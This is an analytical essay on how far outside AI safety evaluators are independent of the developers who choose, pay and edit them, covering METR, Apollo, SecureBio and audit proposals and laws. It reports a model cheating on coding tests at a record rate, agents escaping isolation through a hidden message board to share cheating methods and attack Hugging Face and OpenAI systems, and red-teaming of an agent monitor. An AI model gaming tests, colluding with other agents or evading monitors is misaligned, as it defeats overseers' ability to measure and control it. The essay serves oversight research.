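METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks, and the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same tools. METR usually counts a cheating attempt as a failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that this rule put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. R&D World gives the results for all three ways of counting cheating attempts.

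| What METR did with cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Counted them as successes | over 270 hours |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, though the model's answers are the same in each row. None of the three is simply correct. Finding a hidden answer doesn't show whether a model can do the work, and leaving out the cheating runs meant losing data from several of the longest tasks, which explains the very wide confidence interval. Results beyond 270 hours lie far outside the range that the tasks can measure reliably. METR said it considered none of the figures a robust measurement of the model's abilities.

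If METR had published only the 11.3-hour figure, it would have followed its own standard rule and made no calculation error, but readers would have had a falsely precise idea of what the model could do. A sponsor free to choose the scoring rule after seeing the results could pick whichever figure suited it. A company selling a coding assistant would prefer the high figure, while a company arguing that its model is too weak to be dangerous would prefer the low one. METR published every version, which shows how much room scoring leaves for distortion and how an evaluator can remove it.

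### Unwelcome results that developers let readers see

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, so the company could have objected to the findings. On the same day, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) introduced Sol as the company's new flagship and called the launch safeguards its most robust yet. OpenAI approved the post even though it can't have welcomed a report that its flagship cheats at a record rate.

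Developers also publish unwelcome results about their own models. OpenAI used the score that put GPT-Rosalind-6 over its indicative threshold, and Anthropic warned that Mythos 5 could help attackers if its safeguards were off. In the study by Reuel and colleagues, Meta's reports on its models' environmental impact scored an average of 2.75 out of 3, far above the other large companies. One interviewee said firms now avoid that subject.

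These cases show that developers publish some bad news, but not what share of it they publish. Some of the disclosures may have hurt the company less than they seem to. A warning that a model could help attackers is also evidence that the model is very capable, and a developer competing to sell the most powerful model might not mind customers learning that. This explanation fits METR's finding less well, because few customers want a coding model that looks for the answers instead of solving the problem.

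## Who chooses, pays and edits outside evaluators

METR could report that GPT-5.6 Sol cheats at a record rate because OpenAI's staff approved the post. Developers usually also invite the outside evaluators and decide what they may see and for how long. They sometimes pay the evaluators, and often read the report before anyone else does. Although the outside evaluator runs the test, a developer that keeps all these powers still has a great deal of control over the evaluation.

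In September 2026 the heads of two leading AI developers promised to give up some of their control over outside evaluations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September urging AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. As a first step he wanted embedded evaluators, and according to Reuters he said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, also committed the company to "employee-like access". *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) later cited the access promise in criticizing the company.

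Later that month, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Independent evaluation is one of four safety measures in the one-page document, which Trump has called "morally binding". But Reuters notes that it contains nothing on how the reviews should work, so a developer could apparently comply by choosing any evaluator on almost any terms.

Evaluators and other researchers proposed their own terms in a public letter on 18 September. More than 100 people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed it that day, and more than 200 had by October. The signatories wanted evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, their minimum conditions for independence are that frontier AI companies do not own or govern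 an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment depends on what it finds.

The last condition rules out a bonus for a clean report but not an ordinary fee. An ordinary fee can still come to depend on the findings, even if no contract links the two. If a developer stops hiring evaluators who find problems, each report affects the evaluator's chance of another contract. Something like this happened to Robert Winkle, the cardiologist who lost his industry contracts after he began testing heart drugs more rigorously.

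### Who pays

On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty's work includes red teaming, testing safeguards and assessing whether models behave as intended. AFP reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic added that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company is paying because neither source exists yet.

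Stanciuc also points out that no customer has a larger deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than Accenture. This seems to break the letter's condition about other significant business. It also fits poorly with the requirements for evaluators that Anthropic published in October. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, an evaluator should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

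Accenture is arguably too large to depend on any one client, whereas a small nonprofit might close if it lost the same contract. This argument applies less well to Faculty, whose managers would have a billion-dollar programme to lose. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". When he said this, the two companies were still working out what his evaluators could see and how they would report it.

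METR avoids the problem by funding its own work. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and in September it was discussing embedded work at Anthropic that it would pay for itself. METR can turn down fees more easily than most other evaluators because it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, as it announced in August.

Some critics still question METR's independence. AFP cites David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who objects to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's funding statement doesn't fully answer him, because it covers companies and executives but not investors or ordinary employees, and because people can have close ties without paying each other. But such ties are only a reason to examine METR's work more closely. To show that they had affected the work, Sacks would need to identify something METR got wrong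 or left out in Anthropic's favour.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on alignment.

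METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so in public without revealing the missing text. METR also said its report would describe the scope and limits of its work and the access it had.

These terms come close to what Amodei promised, but he spoke of key findings, and readers also need the evidence. METR's redacted October study of AI research at Anthropic gave readers little way to check its conclusions, so anyone who doubted them had to decide how far to trust METR.

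Other evaluators work under stricter terms than METR. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the third. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, which describes the dangers of the company's models. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

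A company has good reason to start with a trial period, since a new evaluator might misread or leak technical material, but the trial also puts pressure on the evaluator. SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the previous risk report, yet it needs the company's approval for the new review, and the company will then decide whether SecureBio moves beyond the trial. SecureBio may well ignore this pressure, but readers can't tell from a favourable report whether it did. The September pledge, as Reuters quotes it, did not include a trial period.

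When an outside evaluator reviews a developer's own report, the developer also chooses the question. Because it decides what goes into the report, it may have little need to edit the review. METR had reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report earlier in the year. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that the section contained no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted comments on, but relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR saw some of this evidence through other work with the company, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

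Anthropic defends embedded evaluation by comparing it to banking. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does, so regulators place examiners inside it. Clubic reports that Anthropic considers the comparison imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners or negotiate with them over what they may see. METR's access resembles a bank examiner's, but the company it examines granted that access.

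### The dispute over editing

The October terms followed a disagreement. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies were worried that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators as they worked. Another would have stopped anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

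Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

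Anthropic's reply does not rule out that it sought control over some evaluators, and its first tier later included such control. OpenAI's reply is harder to reconcile with its earlier conduct, because its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Its practice may have changed, or OpenAI may have meant only the new agreements. In either case, the terms companies sign matter more than what they demand in negotiations. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had already moved on by 8 October.

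The worry about trade secrets is reasonable. METR works with both companies, and Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly for that reason. Clubic reports that METR's embedded team must keep its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. But the same facts are often both commercial secrets and evidence of danger. The amount of computing power a company uses would interest a competitor, but an evaluator might need it to explain why AI research is accelerating. A rule protecting confidential information can therefore remove the most useful part of a report even if nobody wants to hide bad news.

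How broadly a contract defines confidential information matters more than whether it mentions approval. A contract that Reuters saw can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential at first. If the definition covers all of it, the developer's right to redact amounts to a right to approve what the evaluator publishes.

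Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Reuters that giving evaluators access gives developers leverage. She said evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up for their privileged access. This would hold even if a contract gave the evaluator complete editorial freedom, as long as the developer could decline to renew it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Earlier outside tests, such as those OpenAI arranged for GPT-5, mostly measured a model's abilities before release, for instance in hacking or planning laboratory work. The new assessments cover what happens during training and inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source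 code, training data and monitoring systems.

Apollo has the most detailed published terms. A team of six will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward such subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

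*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes limits on what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

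Apollo's defence is good but limited. The condition on interviews stops an assessor from publishing an engineer's mistaken offhand remark. The right to report a refusal also makes gaps in Apollo's reports more informative than gaps in a system card, because readers should at least learn that OpenAI refused to confirm something. They still can't conclude that the missing fact is bad, because OpenAI may be protecting a commercial secret.

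Mother Jones emphasises that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", and that it selects the employees whom Apollo may interview. Transluce, which will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. Choosing whom an investigator may interview is much like choosing which tests a reader sees. Even if every employee Apollo interviews is honest and well informed, the person who knew about a problem might not be among them.

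METR has more freedom, though within a limited area. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities and designs its own searches and experiments. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. Ideally, METR had wanted evaluators to have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

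Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is the least connected to public assurance. OpenAI says Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to independently assess a company that might buy it.

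Developers selected the evaluator in all of these arrangements. The table compares the other terms that both companies or their evaluators have described.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator examines | The developer's hold on the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No veto on findings; redactions in narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly |
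| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | Must approve publication |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Models, safeguards and alignment | Reporting rules still unsettled in early October |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Can redact confidential evidence; must confirm what employees said unless Apollo can establish it independently |

It is less clear who pays for OpenAI's assessments, apart from METR's, which its funding policy covers.

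Mowshowitz approves of OpenAI's choice of assessors and is glad that the company invited them voluntarily. But he thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access, and he reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He also noticed that OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House Accord without mentioning the pledge, which is much harder to satisfy.

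OpenAI's answer is that this is only a first phase. It says the access will let assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", and it plans further embedded work. That may turn out to be true, and a pilot is a reasonable way to begin. On the published terms, however, "some of the same internal resources" is less than an employee gets, and Mother Jones is right that the company kept more control than its September language suggested. (Its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so Mother Jones has an interest here too, but the terms it criticises don't depend on its account of them alone.)

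### Six days at OpenAI

An earlier investigation at OpenAI had shown how such conditions work in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began using a hidden message board to share ways of cheating, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research to examine the agents' behavior.

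Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the conditions of their work in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July. It asked them back twice in August, for six days in total. They could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices.

The extra visits changed the result because they gave the researchers a different sample. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers reported gaps, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had broken into anything. Transcripts of intruders can show how agents broke in, but they are a poor guide to how a much larger group organised itself. Cotra said that the researchers'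 view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they understood the agents' complex organisation only on the last day. If OpenAI had not invited them back, they could have described the first sample accurately and still published a misleading account.

They also checked the second sample by picking 100 messages from the board at random and trying to trace each one to a transcript. From this they concluded that the agents in their sample were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. An outsider who doesn't know how a sample was selected can look for gaps in it this way if she has a second record of the same events. But OpenAI supplied both records here, and the researchers had to take its word on some points, including that nothing critical had happened between 26 June and 6 July.

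On 28 July, the day before the first visit, METR published its view of what a thorough investigation requires. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators read transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, and OpenAI said it had also closed that model to its own staff. The investigation's scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training.

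Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, because nobody could have read so many transcripts in six days. They assigned much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was analysing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious. An evaluator who refuses a developer's money may still depend on its tools, though here that was probably more of a practical problem than a conflict of interest.

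OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version of the report had over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. For commercial reasons, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback.

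Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that METR relies on good working relationships with companies. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and this "impacted judgment calls" as they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions. They stand by their substantive claims, but no redaction notice would reveal this kind of influence.

This case is difficult for the evidential account. Even if every claim in the report about the evidence is true, as seems likely, the researchers' concern for future access could still have affected which findings they put first and how strongly they worded them. Nobody would have had to ask them, and their motive was respectable, since they wanted the public to learn about the next incident too. But a reader who wants to know how bad this incident was would prefer that the researchers hadn't had to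 think about future access.

The footnote lets her adjust, at least roughly. Suppose that an investigator has found either a serious problem or a minor one, and that a reader thinks the two equally likely. An investigator with no concern for future invitations writes an alarming report 90% of the time if the problem is serious and 10% of the time if it is minor. One who wants to be invited back writes an alarming report only 70% and 5% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

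| Investigator | Confidence that the problem is minor after a reassuring report | Confidence that it is serious after an alarming report |
|---|---|---|
| No concern for future invitations | 90% | 90% |
| Wants to be invited back | 76% | 93% |

The researchers' concern about future access is a reason to discount their praise for OpenAI's openness, which they call an excellent precedent. It doesn't cast doubt on the main findings of their report on Hugging Face, because the report was alarming. Readers will find it hard to judge how much to discount the praise, since nobody outside the drafting process knows what a less careful version would have contained.

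OpenAI kept inviting METR. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found several new weaknesses. The November agreement came after that report. This is some evidence that a developer under public pressure will tolerate an unwelcome report, though it can't show how OpenAI would have reacted to a harsher one.

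The scope of the investigation drew the strongest criticism. *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a *New York Times* article republished by The Indian Express, reported that OpenAI had limited the researchers to the single week of the attack. That slightly overstates the restriction, since the agreed dates ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts came from the last week. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, complained that the investigation had covered only a small part of the incident and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure mattered more than the attack on Hugging Face for judging whether the company had fixed the problem.

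Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee now at the AI Now Institute, rejected the argument from trade secrets. She said outsiders inspect nuclear plants and aircraft even though their makers also care about intellectual property. OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers, supported publication and would use what it had learned to improve later investigations.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, covering the whole two months in less depth. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen it beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their scope. Their investigation therefore gave readers no independent check on OpenAI's account of the break-in to its own systems.

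## Whether disclosure or separation from the sponsor works better

OpenAI could have made its account of the Hugging Face attack easier to trust by publishing more of the evidence, or by letting somebody else choose the investigators, pay them and set the scope of their work. Any developer that commissions a safety evaluation has the same options. With disclosure, the sponsor stays in control but readers learn more about how it used that control. Separation takes some of the control away from the sponsor.

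Different accounts of sponsorship bias support different remedies. If biased research is wrong because researchers make false claims about their data, as Reutlinger argues, full reporting should help a great deal, since readers who have all the data can check the claims. Anyone who thinks the sponsor's identity shouldn't by itself count for or against a result has the same reason to ask for disclosure. In Leefmann's case of the heart drugs, however, complete reports of the approval trials wouldn't have helped, because the problem was what the trials measured. A panel chosen without the companies' involvement might have insisted on counting deaths.

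Whether disclosure or separation works better is partly a question of fact, and Reutlinger's and Wilholt's accounts don't settle it by themselves. Reutlinger could welcome independent testers because they may make fewer false claims, and Wilholt could welcome a strict reporting rule because it gives researchers a convention to rely on.

### What a full report contains

The most detailed proposal for disclosure is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up with advice from 23 outside experts. A reviewer scores a report on 28 criteria, giving one point, half a point or nothing for each.

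To get full marks, a developer has to say which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were on, how the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities and how many times they ran the test. It must also say what score would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability, and whether it chose that score before or after seeing the result. In one sample answer, a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, is strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills, and a higher score calls for more testing. The developer should also report how much time its staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements among them.

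A developer loses no marks for withholding details that could help someone build a weapon, as long as it shows the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about them.

A standard like this would have exposed some gaps in earlier reports. Meta's one sentence on chemical and biological risks for Llama 3.1, which didn't identify the version the company had tested, would have scored close to zero.

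But McCaslin and colleagues grade only the reporting. They point out that a report can meet their standard even if its tests are badly flawed, as long as readers can see the flaws. Their criteria also cover only the tests in the report. A developer that uses 50 questions from a test of 200 must explain how it picked them, but one that publishes three tests out of ten doesn't have to mention the other seven. In the earlier invented example, a developer could earn full marks on all three published tests, and readers still couldn't tell whether to be 87% or 51% confident that the model was safe.

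### Registering tests in advance

Advance registration is a form of disclosure that can reveal missing tests. Before testing, the developer gives an outside body a list of the tests it plans to run, the model version, the scoring rule and the result that would count as a warning. The outside body dates and keeps the list. When the developer publishes its report, readers can compare it with the list and ask about anything that has disappeared or changed. Turner and colleagues found the missing antidepressant trials because the FDA had such a list. Under STREAM, a developer gets credit for saying whether it registered its predictions, but it doesn't have to register anything.

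Heart research offers some evidence of what registration does. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had supported. (One was CAST, the trial that exposed the heart drugs.)

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
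|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Researchers who register a trial must name its main outcome in advance. Before 2000, they could measure several outcomes and present the most successful one as the main outcome. Kaplan and Irvin found that in 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If researchers had been able to make that measure the main outcome, they could have reported success in 12 to 14 trials, depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on their registered outcome. That is a success rate of 48% to 56%, almost the same as before 2000.

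The explanation is plausible, but a before-and-after comparison can't establish it. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have produced the same pattern. Ordinary heart care was improving, which makes it harder for an added treatment to show a benefit. The institute also became much more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one other explanation, that later trials compared treatments with more effective alternatives, because about 60% of the trials in both periods used a placebo. They don't claim that registration caused the change.

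The dates of the trials raise another doubt. A law passed in 1997 created the register, but 12 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding by 1996. The researchers on those 12 trials can't have registered until the work was under way, so registration can't have influenced how they designed the trials, though it may have limited what they could do with their results.

It would be harder to ensure that AI tests were registered before they were run than it is for drug trials. A company can hardly run a large drug trial in secret and register it afterwards, because the trial takes years and needs hundreds of patients. An AI developer can put a set of questions to its model in an afternoon, look at the score and then register the test as if it were new. It might also have good reasons to change its plan, as when OpenAI sent SecureBio an updated variant of GPT-6.2 Astra halfway through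 testing. A register could allow dated amendments, but somebody would still need to look inside the company to check that it was registering its tests honestly.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence for separation comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, auditors needed a certificate, could lose it for a false report, and couldn't audit the same factory more than three years in a row.

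Hardly anyone trusted the audit results. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 to carry out. Auditors were evidently skipping some measurements and making up the numbers.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator on an experiment with 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half under the old system and made four changes for the rest, which they had picked at random:

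- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeated ones earned more (52,500 rupees) and the least accurate earned less (35,000).

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories under the old system, without telling the auditors. They found that 29% of audits there had wrongly reported pollution below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to do this, a fall of about 80%.

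Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself and found that the firms reported more truthfully when the factory hadn't chosen or paid them. So the gap didn't arise simply because the new system attracted more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system than at the others, with most of the improvement at the dirtiest ones. The regulator saves its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so an honest report posed the greatest risk to them.

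Duflo and colleagues chose the factories at random, so their evidence about cause is much stronger than Kaplan and Irvin's. It also counts against relying on disclosure alone, because auditors under the old system filed their readings in a standard format that regulations required, and many of the readings were false.

But the four changes were made together, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered. Duflo and colleagues think each depended on the others. Repeating some readings wouldn't do much if factories could still pick lenient auditors, and choosing auditors at random wouldn't help if the fee didn't cover the work. The higher fee alone probably wouldn't have been enough. Doing the job properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping the measurements, but the new fee was only about 21,000 rupees higher than the old one. An auditor who cared only about that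 year's profit would have kept the extra money and continued to invent numbers.

The 80% improvement in Gujarat is unlikely to carry over to AI evaluation, because the old system there was corrupt and there is no evidence that groups such as METR or SecureBio make up results. Gujarat's regulator could also close a factory, whereas many AI evaluations have no legal consequences.

A more basic difference is that the factories had never chosen which tests to run. Regulations listed the pollutants, and the auditors and the colleges measured them in the same way. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a sponsor stops choosing and paying the evaluator, but not what happens when it stops choosing the tests. The sponsor's choice of tests is the larger worry about system cards. An AI developer with a randomly assigned auditor could still mislead readers by deciding which dangers the auditor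 looked for.

### Levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose auditing whole companies, which would cover more of these choices. Auditors would examine a developer's models, computing hardware and decision-making, and rate their confidence on a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Length | What could still go undetected | Independence | Rough cost |
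|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Any deliberate concealment | Auditor discloses conflicts of interest | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Sophisticated fraud, hidden training runs | Several sources of income, waiting periods between jobs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Developer may not pay the auditor | Several million dollars a year |
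| AAL-4 | Continuous | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word. At AAL-2 they can see samples of its testing logs, and Brundage and colleagues expect them to catch a developer that publishes only its favourable results. A small sample might be enough. Suppose a developer ran ten tests and left out seven. If an auditor picks two tests from the log at random, the chance that both were published is 3/10 × 2/9, or about 7%, so she has about a 93% chance of finding an omission. But this works only if the log is complete, and an AAL-2 auditor has to assume that the company isn't actively deceiving her.

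When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. An auditor is better placed than an ordinary reader to draw that conclusion from missing information, because she knows what she asked for.

Brundage and colleagues also think it isn't enough to ban fees that depend on the findings, so they suggest that the money could instead come from insurers, a pool run by a regulator, an industry levy, or the businesses that use AI in risky settings. They don't choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they want progress by the end of 2026.

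The AAL proposal delays the most important separation, a ban on payment by the developer, until AAL-3. It recommends AAL-1 for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. Its January 2026 estimate was that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 if investment started soon. But a payment rule doesn't need the advanced monitoring technology that is delaying the rest of AAL-3. Gujarat's central pool paid ordinary auditors for ordinary visits, and a similar pool could pay for an AAL-1 audit now.

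Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, that could gain from its proposals. That is a reason to scrutinise the suggestion that insurers should pay for audits, though the argument for it doesn't depend on who made it.

### Testing without an invitation

Researchers who test a model without being invited are already separate from the sponsor, since they choose their own questions and find their own funding. But they may be breaking the developer's rules. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven major developers and found that none fully protected such researchers. Terms of service often banned the research, for instance by forbidding users to bypass a model's safeguards, and researchers who reported flaws risked losing their accounts or facing legal action.

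One proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test a model in good faith. Software companies often make such promises to people who look for security flaws. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI developers to make the same promise. Brundage and colleagues support the idea but would protect only people who follow established good practice, so that an attacker couldn't escape liability by claiming to be a researcher.

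A safe harbour is cheap and reduces the sponsor's control over who tests the model and what they test for. It doesn't improve access, since uninvited researchers would still get the model only after release and with its safeguards on.

### What the law requires

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of leading AI developers, under SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer apart from the fee, and the fee can't depend on the results, according to *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a summary by the law firm McDermott written before the governor signed the bill. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, says the developer must give the auditor whatever it reasonably needs, including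 unredacted versions of published documents.

This gives auditors a legal claim to evidence that METR had to negotiate for. But the developer still picks the auditor, pays the fee and can choose a different one next year. In that respect, the law resembles the old system in Gujarat, which also had rules about who could be an auditor.

The audit is also narrow. It covers compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, the documents in which companies say how they will manage catastrophic risks (DLA Piper, 2026). Companies are checked against "their own standards", as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) puts it. An auditor could catch a company that skipped a test it had promised to run. But the auditor might have nothing to report if the company had never promised to test for some danger, or had openly weakened its promises, as Anthropic did in February.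 Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that audits must follow generally accepted auditing standards, which are only beginning to exist for frontier AI.

New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, but it was removed from the law during negotiations that, according to the NYU center, industry heavily influenced. California doesn't require audits either, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but it has created a voluntary system. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026. SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January, sets up independent verification organisations that can assess AI models. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it as a voluntary framework under a state agency. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity,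 according to CIO Dive.

California will therefore help to decide which evaluators count as respectable, but developers can still choose not to use one. Even a voluntary system could make the lack of an assessment more informative, because if most developers got one from a recognised organisation, customers would wonder why the others hadn't.

Brundage and colleagues explain that companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models agree to independent external evaluations, including after a model goes on the market, as long as they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs and complies is presumed to be obeying the EU's AI Act. As of January 2026, many developers had signed, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not. The exception for companies that can't find an evaluator is understandable while there are so few, but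 it leaves the search to the company, which has the least interest in finding one. Article 92 of the AI Act goes further towards separation by allowing the European Commission, in some circumstances, to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

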